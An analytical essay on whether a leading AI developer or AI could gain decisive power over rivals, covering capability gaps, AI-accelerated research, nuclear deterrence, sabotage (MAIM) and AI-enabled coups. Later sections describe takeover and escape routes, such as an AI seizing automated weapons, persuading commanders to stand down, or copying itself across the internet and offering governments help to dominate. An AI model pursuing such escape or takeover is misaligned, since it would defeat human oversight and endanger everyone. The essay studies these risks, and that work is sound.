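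Public tests may also understate the lead, because trailing developers can tune their models to questions that everyone has seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on the private ones. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap on one popular index shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Only 23 of the 324 open models it tracks beat all earlier open models, so very few developers are keeping up.

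### Stronger models that nobody has released

All these figures leave out models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. Counting Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speedup in its progress from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

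Nobody outside the AI developers knows how far ahead their internal models are. The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which plots some internal Anthropic models alongside released ones. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 index points higher. Anthropic was then gaining 29 points a year on its own version of the index, so the gap is about three weeks of progress. That is a small lead, but METR's assessment covers only one company, and the comparison only two of its internal models.

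Unreleased models change the gap between two developers only if one holds back more progress than the other. If Anthropic and OpenAI each held back four months of progress, the gap between them would be the same as it looks in public. But an open-weight developer that releases its best work at once and appears to be three months behind them would really be seven months behind. If two companies looked tied in public, but one had released everything and the other had held back a year's progress, the second would be a year ahead.

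A company could gain a hidden lead without anybody planning it. If it judged its best model too dangerous to sell, it could still use that model to help develop the next one, and public rankings would then be a poor guide to who was ahead.

### How a delay in months becomes a ratio

METR's "time horizon" helps quantify Beren's point that a lead becomes decisive only if it is much longer than the time it takes for capability to double. An AI has a two-hour time horizon if it would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR times professionals on software tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

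Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, a leader that is *d* months ahead can handle tasks longer than its follower's by a factor of

2^(*d* ÷ *T*).

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
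| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 11 | 128 |

At the current pace, a developer three months behind can automate tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If the length of tasks AI can automate doubled every month, the same developer could automate tasks only an eighth as long as the leader's.

Exponential growth keeps this ratio constant because the doubling time never changes. When the leader reaches 27 hours, a follower three months behind is at about 15, and when the leader reaches 270 hours, the follower is at about 150. The gap in hours grows tenfold, so the leader can do more tasks that the follower can't, even though the ratio is the same.

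Growth that is faster than exponential widens the ratio even if the delay stays the same. One example is hyperbolic growth, in which capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some final date. If the leader has *m* months left before that date and the follower is *d* months behind, the ratio between them is

(*m* + *d*) ÷ *m*.

A three-month lead then puts the leader 13 per cent ahead with two years left before the curve reaches infinity, 50 per cent ahead with six months left and 300 per cent ahead with one month left. No real technology can follow the curve to infinity, but a modest lead could become enormous before progress fell below the curve.

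The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress is exponential or hyperbolic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the records from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability. But a single acceleration raises the ratio between leader and follower only once, and the ratio would keep growing only if the doubling time kept shrinking.

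Task length also does not measure power, since an AI that can handle tasks twice as long does not have twice the money or twice as many allies. METR warns that its tasks are self-contained, mostly about software and scorable by a computer, and that models do worse on messier work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models still do worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

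The computer scientist Ramez Naam thinks that charts of the length of tasks AI can complete are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's.

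Naam's criticism is strong against reading "27 hours" as more than a day of ordinary professional work, but weaker against the ratios between models. If the chart exaggerated every model's time horizon 33-fold, the leader's horizon would still be 1.8 times as long as that of a follower three months behind. However, Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implies. If that slower rate is correct, a three-month lead gives a ratio of less than 1.8.

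### A decisive lead without a sudden takeoff

Christiano has described the future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People who share this expectation often conclude that several powers would keep one another in check, as the great powers did in the nineteenth century. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's description but not this conclusion, and put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

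He believes that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would have had an excellent chance of defeating all the armies of 1910. No state ever had the opportunity, because none got 30 years ahead of its rivals. But if history ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

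Hanson and others object that to get so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers that it would only have to hoard more discoveries than anyone else. Suppose the world publishes 200 discoveries a month, while project A makes ten more and project B makes eight more, which they keep secret from each other and everyone else. After a year, A can use 2,520 discoveries and B can use 2,496. A has the most, although it made less than 5 per cent of them itself. If both projects make their discoveries in the same order, B needs three more months to make the 24 it lacks after one year, and six more months to make the 48 it lacks after two.

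Kokotajlo is right that a leader can widen its lead without outproducing the rest of the world. But in this example A always has less than 1 per cent more discoveries than B, and that proportion stays the same over time. A could dominate B only if its secret discoveries were unusually important or sped up later discoveries. Kokotajlo's simple model leaves out that feedback, and he expects the gap to grow much faster with it.

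The leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research would, because the people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still took four years longer to test a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thinks an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project would. The leader would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors were already willing to fund companies like DeepMind through years of losses.

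Kokotajlo imagines the leader's advantage narrowing to six months and equates this with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which is too high. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and most of that range falls short of his own 30-year standard. For a seven-month lead to equal 30 years, history would have to run about 50 times faster, and for a three-month lead, about 120 times faster. By his standard, then, a lead the size of today's public gaps would be decisive only in a very fast takeoff.

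The historical comparison also assumes that the leader has everything a more advanced state would have. Germany in 1939 had 30 more years of factories, fuel supplies and trained pilots, as well as better designs. An AI company with the best software would start with the same factories as everyone else.

He thinks that if the followers tried to unite, they would find it harder to pool AI research than to embargo a country's trade, because progress in research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. That was a fair description of AI research in 2019, but it becomes less true as AI does more of the work, since two companies could share a research model by copying a file. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project with a decisive lead. But a coalition of many governments or companies would be much less dangerous than a single AI, because its members could check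 one another.

Only part of his forecast has come true since 2019. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet", and they largely have about their research methods. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". But both Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to very capable models, which shows everyone else what is possible and gives them a tool for catching up.

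### AI that improves the next AI

Kokotajlo's model leaves out the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, which has begun to appear. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the change.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it in three steps:

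1. Capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and on how efficiently the training uses it. AI research improves only the efficiency, which would therefore have to improve roughly two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour.
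3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the present figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated the effect at about twelve. Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain, and the square root is a convenient assumption that nobody has established.

A small METR experiment shows how a better model might produce a bigger lead. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours trying to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave some Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

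Opus 4.6 came out about four months before Fable 5. Suppose the newer model gives every researcher at the leading company a 1.8-fold gain, and Cotra's square-root rule holds. The leader would then progress about 1.3 times as fast as a rival whose researchers have only the older model, and in a year the rival would fall roughly another three months behind. This is only an illustration, because the experiment was a pilot with a single task of a kind that suits AI particularly well.

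It also assumes that the rival must use the older model. If the leader sells its newest model, followers can use it in their own research, and the advantage mostly disappears. Keeping the best models private would therefore hide the lead and also deny followers the tool that lets the leader improve faster. Even a public model is not equally useful to everyone. Mowshowitz also quotes Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do.

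A shortage of computing power could still stop the feedback from running away. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously did. He takes the doubling as proof that extra labour can speed up progress at least somewhat without more chips. But he thinks a lack of chips for experiments could become the limit a little later, and he still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". If he is right about chips, whoever had the most would gain the biggest lead. That would help a rich company stay ahead, though outsiders can see a data centre much more easily than a clever algorithm.

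nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is the main cause at all. OpenAI's models sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have contributed much, and most people credit large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems. Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. Its speed-up would then be an example of a follower catching up, and would give no reason to expect a widening lead. Choosing between these explanations requires the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

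### The jump in pretraining

OpenAI has been more open about its progress in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well the model predicts text it has not seen, usually with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. A model with a perplexity of four is about as uncertain as someone guessing which of four cards comes next. "Loss" is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

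In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models on a sample of its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

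There is an ordinary explanation for this improvement, though if AI had caused it, that would be good evidence that the leaders were about to pull far ahead. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and used computing power it could not exploit before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account. He also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and says OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

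If the delayed-research explanation is right, a company can store up two years of improvements and then deliver them within about six months, so a rival that looked stuck could overtake the leader with little warning.

Loss also measures only part of capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The general indexes don't show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

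Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI by publishing his own company's curve, which also showed loss falling over time. But loss depends partly on a company's choice of test text and how its software divides text into pieces, so nobody can tell from the two curves who is ahead.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures to support a plan for companies to slow down together. Each company would stop at an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Followers could then catch up with a leader that was waiting at the limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Companies might instead improve their models through more effective reinforcement learning. They might also spend the wait finding better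 ways to train, which is how Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern. A company that found better training methods would look level with its rivals until the limit rose, and then move well ahead.

### What followers can copy

Followers always have the advantage of knowing what works. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. A follower can also train its model on the leader's answers, a method called distillation. However, followers can copy only what already exists. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

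If copying took a fixed number of months, accelerating progress would leave followers with a shrinking share of the leader's ability. So far, copying has sped up as well. The best open model was nearly ten months behind in December 2024 and about three months behind in mid-2026, according to the same index. In early 2025, METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, a ten-month lead lets the leader complete tasks about 2.7 times as long as a follower can. At the present rate, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 1.8. This comparison mixes two measures and leaves out unreleased models, but it gives no sign that followers are falling further behind in proportion.

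Theft is faster than copying, because someone who steals a model's trained parameters has the model at once, however many years of secret discoveries went into it. AI companies can't assume their defences will hold, since OpenAI has reported a breach of its own research infrastructure in July 2026, during tests of its models' hacking ability. But a thief with few chips can run only a few copies, and would have to steal again to get the leader's next model.

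Ideas also spread when employees leave for competitors or start their own companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by late 2026 its models had overtaken OpenAI's. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so companies there can do little to stop this. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may know how the best models work, so fewer ideas could leak this way. But the same change would make stolen models more valuable, because a model that can do research contains much of the know-how.

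Falling costs spread old abilities more than new ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. This doesn't directly reduce the leader's advantage, but a follower may not need to catch up to be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3, then six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. A leader that relies on ordinary software is also exposed to such attacks, so rivals could sabotage it while still behind.

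The leader can also increase its lead without discovering anything, by merging with the company in second place. If the second company is one month behind and the third is six, a merger turns a one-month lead into a six-month lead. At the present doubling rate, that raises the leader's advantage over its nearest rival from a factor of 1.2 to 3.2. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies absorbing their competitors like this in his reply to Buterin. But a merger of two leading AI companies would be nearly impossible to hide, unlike a secret model, and governments could forbid it.

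## Whether a lead can be turned into control over others

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its one serious rival, the Soviet Union, was recovering from a war that had wrecked much of the Soviet economy. Yet the United States did not take control of the Soviet Union, or even keep it out of Eastern Europe.

### Why the atomic monopoly did not bring control

The American nuclear lead was smaller than it looked. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly, lists two warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could ready two per day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay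 took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack of 303 runs. No crew hit its target, and half the bombs would have missed by nearly two miles or more.

The Soviet Union could also threaten Western Europe, which the United States badly wanted to protect. It had about 175 army divisions and could have raised 320 within a month, while the Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack there. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in six months, or perhaps two. Their war plans therefore began with a retreat, followed by a slow campaign of atomic bombing. They didn't expect the bombing to defeat the Soviet Union, because victory would still have required a huge army.

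Some people put more weight on American reluctance. President Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and said he prayed that he would never have to use them again. But in September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use them in a war. The years after the monopoly give this explanation some support, because the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union for over a decade and still did not attack. By then, though, an attack risked atomic retaliation, so this restraint does not clearly show what the United States would have done with a longer monopoly.

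American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes how badly they forecast the first Soviet bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gave Congress estimates ranging from 5 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviet test came in August 1949. People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew he controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, which did slow the Soviet project, but he had not expected Stalin to be willing to sacrifice the rest of the economy to build a bomb. A government that expects to stay ahead for another five years has little reason to start a terrible war now.

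The monopoly did have some effect. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that fear of the bomb helped keep Stalin cautious. He dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 and did not press his demands on Turkey. In June 1948 he blockaded the Western-held part of Berlin, but he accepted defeat when the Americans got round the blockade. The study acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about the bomb during the Berlin crisis, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war after losing millions of people in the last one. Even on the study's reading, the bomb made the Soviet Union more careful at the edges of the territory it controlled but did not weaken its hold inside them, because a threat to destroy Moscow was hard to believe in a dispute over who governed Warsaw.

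A developer with a much better AI would not have to spend years building a stockpile, because it could run as many copies of the AI as its hardware allowed. But it would have the same delivery problem if its plan required equipment that nobody had built yet. It might also misjudge its lead, as Groves did, since its rivals would keep their best models secret too. The American case is least useful as a guide to an attack that doesn't kill anyone, because Truman was reluctant to destroy cities and might have felt differently about a weapon that only disabled the Soviet army.

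### Hacking as a test

Cyberattacks are the most plausible candidate for such a weapon, because they need no bombers and can reach thousands of targets at once. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

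Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, because they can then fix them, while an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working break-in. If both sides had a model that had improved mainly at turning flaws into break-ins, it would help attackers more than defenders. Defenders would still benefit, because a maintainer with a list of 500 bugs needs to know which ones are dangerous.

Glasswing gave defenders a head start of uncertain length. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards don't restrict anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos, attackers could expect an unrestricted equivalent around October or November 2026.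 Defenders would have had about half a year to find their flaws, fix them and get everyone to install the fixes. Getting fixes installed is often the slowest step, and Epoch AI's test of GLM 5.3 on the Firefox browser showed that a published fix can help an attacker who acts before users update.

How much a head start protects defenders depends on whether their model and the attackers' model miss the same flaws. Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws and that the defenders find 900 of them with their model and fix them. If the attackers' model misses the same flaws, it will find none of the remaining 100. If it also finds nine flaws in ten, but which ones it misses is unrelated to which ones the defenders' model missed, it will find about 90 of them, and the attackers may need only one. A better model is likely to find some of the flaws an earlier one missed, so defenders would need a new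 head start with every generation of models.

A mathematical proof can end this cycle for the flaws it covers. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after patching bugs. Proofs like these used to take experts years, and the one for the operating-system core seL4 took 20 person-years. Once a property has been proved, an attacker can't break it by being cleverer. The proofs also partly answer Kokotajlo's worry that defenders couldn't trust the AIs that build their tools, because a separate program checks each proof regardless of who wrote it.

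Someone still has to choose what to prove. One of Anthropic's examples is that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on a RISC-V processor, given any input up to a set size. A program could meet that standard and still show a customer's records to the wrong person, and no proof about software will stop an employee from giving away a password. The 123 libraries are good evidence that AI can make defence much cheaper, but a hospital or power company runs a great deal of code that nobody has verified.

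The defenders in Glasswing also had an advantage they could lose: the company with the strongest model wanted to help them. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers what would happen if it didn't. She thinks people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI research sped up enormously, a company a few months ahead might have a model so much better than any other that nothing else could defend against it. People would then depend on Claude to protect them from Claude, and the army and police would depend on one company. Or the company might not sell its best AI at all and instead use it to design weapons.

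Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has a private advantage. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and have a third party check that they comply with both rules. Selling every model would prevent the secret lead she fears, but it conflicts with how Anthropic handled Mythos in April. If anyone could have bought Mythos on the day Anthropic's staff began to use it, attackers and defenders would have gained access at the same time. A rule that gave vetted defenders access first would avoid this, though somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender.

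### From networks to armies

An AI that completely controlled a country's networks might still be unable to defeat its army. Steckler (2026) argues this in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, drawing on experience as a company commander in the US military. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The American armed forces have over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate and physically guard most of the military's equipment, and keep it off the internet.

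Steckler sees three ways around this obstacle. An AI could take over weapons that the armed forces had already automated, build weapons of its own, or get commanders to order their troops to stand down. The first would work only if the armed forces had automated much more than they have now. Today's military drones mostly have human pilots and narrow software, and crews still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Armed forces also change slowly. Some American cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler expects people to become more alert to the risk during the years it would take to automate.

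The argument is persuasive about how hard it would be to conquer the United States with hacked drones in the next few years, but it is weaker as a general limit. The pace of peacetime procurement is a poor guide to what generals would do if a rival's automated forces were beating theirs. A helicopter that is safe from hackers still needs fuel, spare parts and orders, and most of these depend on networks that hackers may be able to break into. Even if each route is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one works is higher. If each of Steckler's three routes had an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 27 per cent.

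Persuading commanders to stand down would require the fewest machines. An AI, or the state that controlled it, would have to convince them that resistance was hopeless or would bring unacceptable losses. A demonstration might be enough against most countries, but the threat to a country with nuclear weapons would have to outweigh that country's ability to destroy the attacker's cities.

### Whether superintelligence could cancel nuclear weapons

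Nuclear deterrence works if a country hit by a surprise attack would still have enough weapons to ruin the attacker. The main nuclear powers therefore hide some of their missiles in submarines or move them around on land. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe several ways AI might remove this protection. It might find the submarines and launchers, intercept the missiles that survived a first strike, or produce deceptions so elaborate that the victim's leaders couldn't tell what was happening. They say a state that achieved this would have a "strategic monopoly" and be able to decide what happened to its rivals.

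The attacker would have to come extremely close to perfection. Suppose that the victim has *W* warheads, that a first strike destroys a share *s* of them, and that missile defence stops a share *d* of the rest. The number that arrive is, on average,

*W*(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

For a victim with 400 warheads, the results are:

| Destroyed before launch | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
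|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

If each warhead's fate were independent, an average of 0.4 would still mean about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city. A leader might seriously consider only the last case in the table, where that chance is about 4 per cent. In practice, the failures would probably not be independent. If the attacker had misunderstood how to detect submarines, the whole fleet might survive. No one could rehearse the full attack, so the attacker would be relying on a calculation about events that had never happened.

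James Fearon doubts these schemes in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. The countermeasures he has in mind might include building cheap decoys of mobile launchers or moving the real ones more often. The threatened country would also have AI of its own, and Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might in some respects make nuclear weapons easier to protect. The attacker would have to find nearly all of the country's missiles, because the defender only needs to keep a few hidden.

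Rendall and colleagues counter by citing the view that a superintelligence would have powers like those people used to ascribe to gods. On that view, wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear power is like a gorilla wondering how humans might defeat it. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we can't conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but an argument from unimaginable powers supports only the belief that deterrence might fail, not that it probably would.

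The length of the lead is a better guide, because covering an ocean with sensors would take a lot of physical construction. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. At ten times the normal pace, the three-month lead between some AI developers today would equal two and a half years of normal progress. The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons in the 1940s, against a country that had none. To disarm a nuclear power, a leader would probably need either a much longer lead or much faster progress, and it would have to finish building before the other side noticed and adapted.

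The other side's way of adapting could itself be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed, and that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to automate their launch decisions. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could disagree about who was ahead and both enter a war expecting to win, even if one had already been hacked without knowing it. Even if deterrence survives superintelligence, it could be more likely to fail by accident.

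Nuclear weapons also protect a country only against threats grave enough to justify using them. A state might have drones and cyberweapons that could beat any conventional army while its rivals kept a working nuclear deterrent, a position Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance". It could then take over its rivals' export markets, win over their allies and disable a few satellites, and nuclear war would never look like a sensible response. That would give it enormous influence, though its rivals could still run their own countries, as Stalin did.

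Even that influence would not follow automatically from having the best AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argues that if the United States or China built AGI, the country would have to apply it to particular tasks to gain wealth and power. The AI would also have to do those tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes this would not work. The report lists economic growth, influence over information and new weapons among the ways AGI could shift the balance of power. It also lists loss of control and political upheaval, either of which could leave the country that built AGI first weaker than before.

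### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that doubted its nuclear weapons would protect it could try to stop a rival's AI project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. Those rivals might spy on it, quietly corrupt the training of its models, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

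Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a reason to intervene in a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled the system and would endanger everyone, including itself, if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage. They recommend that governments agree in advance on how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

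The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence leaves out that MAIM requires a government to attack first, in peacetime, because of what a computer program might soon be able to do. Under mutual assured destruction, a government would be responding to an attack that had already started, and a wave of missiles is hard to mistake for anything else.

That requires knowing how far the program has got. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not a discovery that makes training ten times as efficient. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a single event nor observable. The United States detected the Soviet atomic test within a month because a nuclear explosion leaves traces in the air. But it had failed to judge how close the test was, partly because it had no agents in the Soviet Union. Spying on AI companies may be easier, since they employ thousands of people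 and sell their products to the public, but the models that matter most are the ones they haven't released.

Rivals would also need to agree on where the red line was. According to Gordin, forecasters of the Soviet bomb meant different things by it. Some meant a working reactor, others a first test or a stockpile with aircraft to deliver it, so they could all say "five years" without agreeing. A rule against "bids for dominance" is ambiguous in the same way. Even a more specific line, such as the point at which AI largely automates AI research, would be hard to detect. METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could say only that it was plausible the company's July 2026 models had passed an early warning threshold for this. A foreign government would have much worse evidence when deciding whether to attack. Each month's progress would also look much like the last, so there might never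 be a time when an attack seemed clearly justified.

A rival may not believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States has not always been willing to act, however. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China was far weaker and had no bomb with which to retaliate, and China tested one in 1964.

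A rough calculation shows how these doubts add up. Let *p* be the chance that a rival's project would give it decisive control, *r* the share of that danger that an attack would remove, and *q* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If a government thinks that nuclear war would be *k* times as bad as being dominated, it should attack only if

*p* > *kq* ÷ *r*.

Suppose *k* is 3. A bombing raid that would certainly stop the project but had a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war would be worthwhile only if *p* was above 30 per cent. If the raid would remove only half the danger, because the rival had copies of its models elsewhere, *p* would have to be above 60 per cent. A covert cyberattack that would remove a fifth of the danger, with a 1 per cent chance of war, would be worthwhile if *p* was above 15 per cent. A cyberattack is therefore a more believable threat than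 bombing, even though it achieves less.

Sabotage might be enough if the lead was short. A cyberattack that set the front-runner back three months would cancel a three-month lead, and its rivals could try again later. But Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and the front-runner would have the best AI for protecting its own computers. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whom they cite, think mutual sabotage probably won't work.

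Sabotage would work poorly against an AI that had already escaped its developer. Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence to spread copies of itself through the internet, so destroying the data centre where it began would come too late. They quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might also send its code to governments with little to lose, along with instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. MAIM could still reduce the chance of such an escape if it made states build AI more slowly, but it could also make them hide their projects, and dangerous ones would then be harder to detect.

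MAIM therefore seems more likely to worry whoever is ahead than to reliably stop them. It would work best against a large, conspicuous project that was months from success and had only a small lead. It would be least likely to stop a secret project that was improving very fast, which is the kind people have most reason to fear.

### Taking over a state first

All these obstacles face an outsider who tries to overpower a state, but an insider might avoid most of them. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to begin with a coup in the country that leads in AI, probably the United States. The plotters would then control that country's army and nuclear weapons instead of having to defeat them. The coup would resemble an AI takeover, except that the superhuman AI would seize power for a small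 group instead of for itself.

This changes how to read Steckler's evidence. Soldiers who guard their helicopters against hackers would normally still obey a president, and a president who wanted more reliable subordinates could replace people with machines, citing efficiency. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people refuse. An army of obedient AIs would remove that check, though the project would take years and would have to survive objections from officers, legislators and courts.

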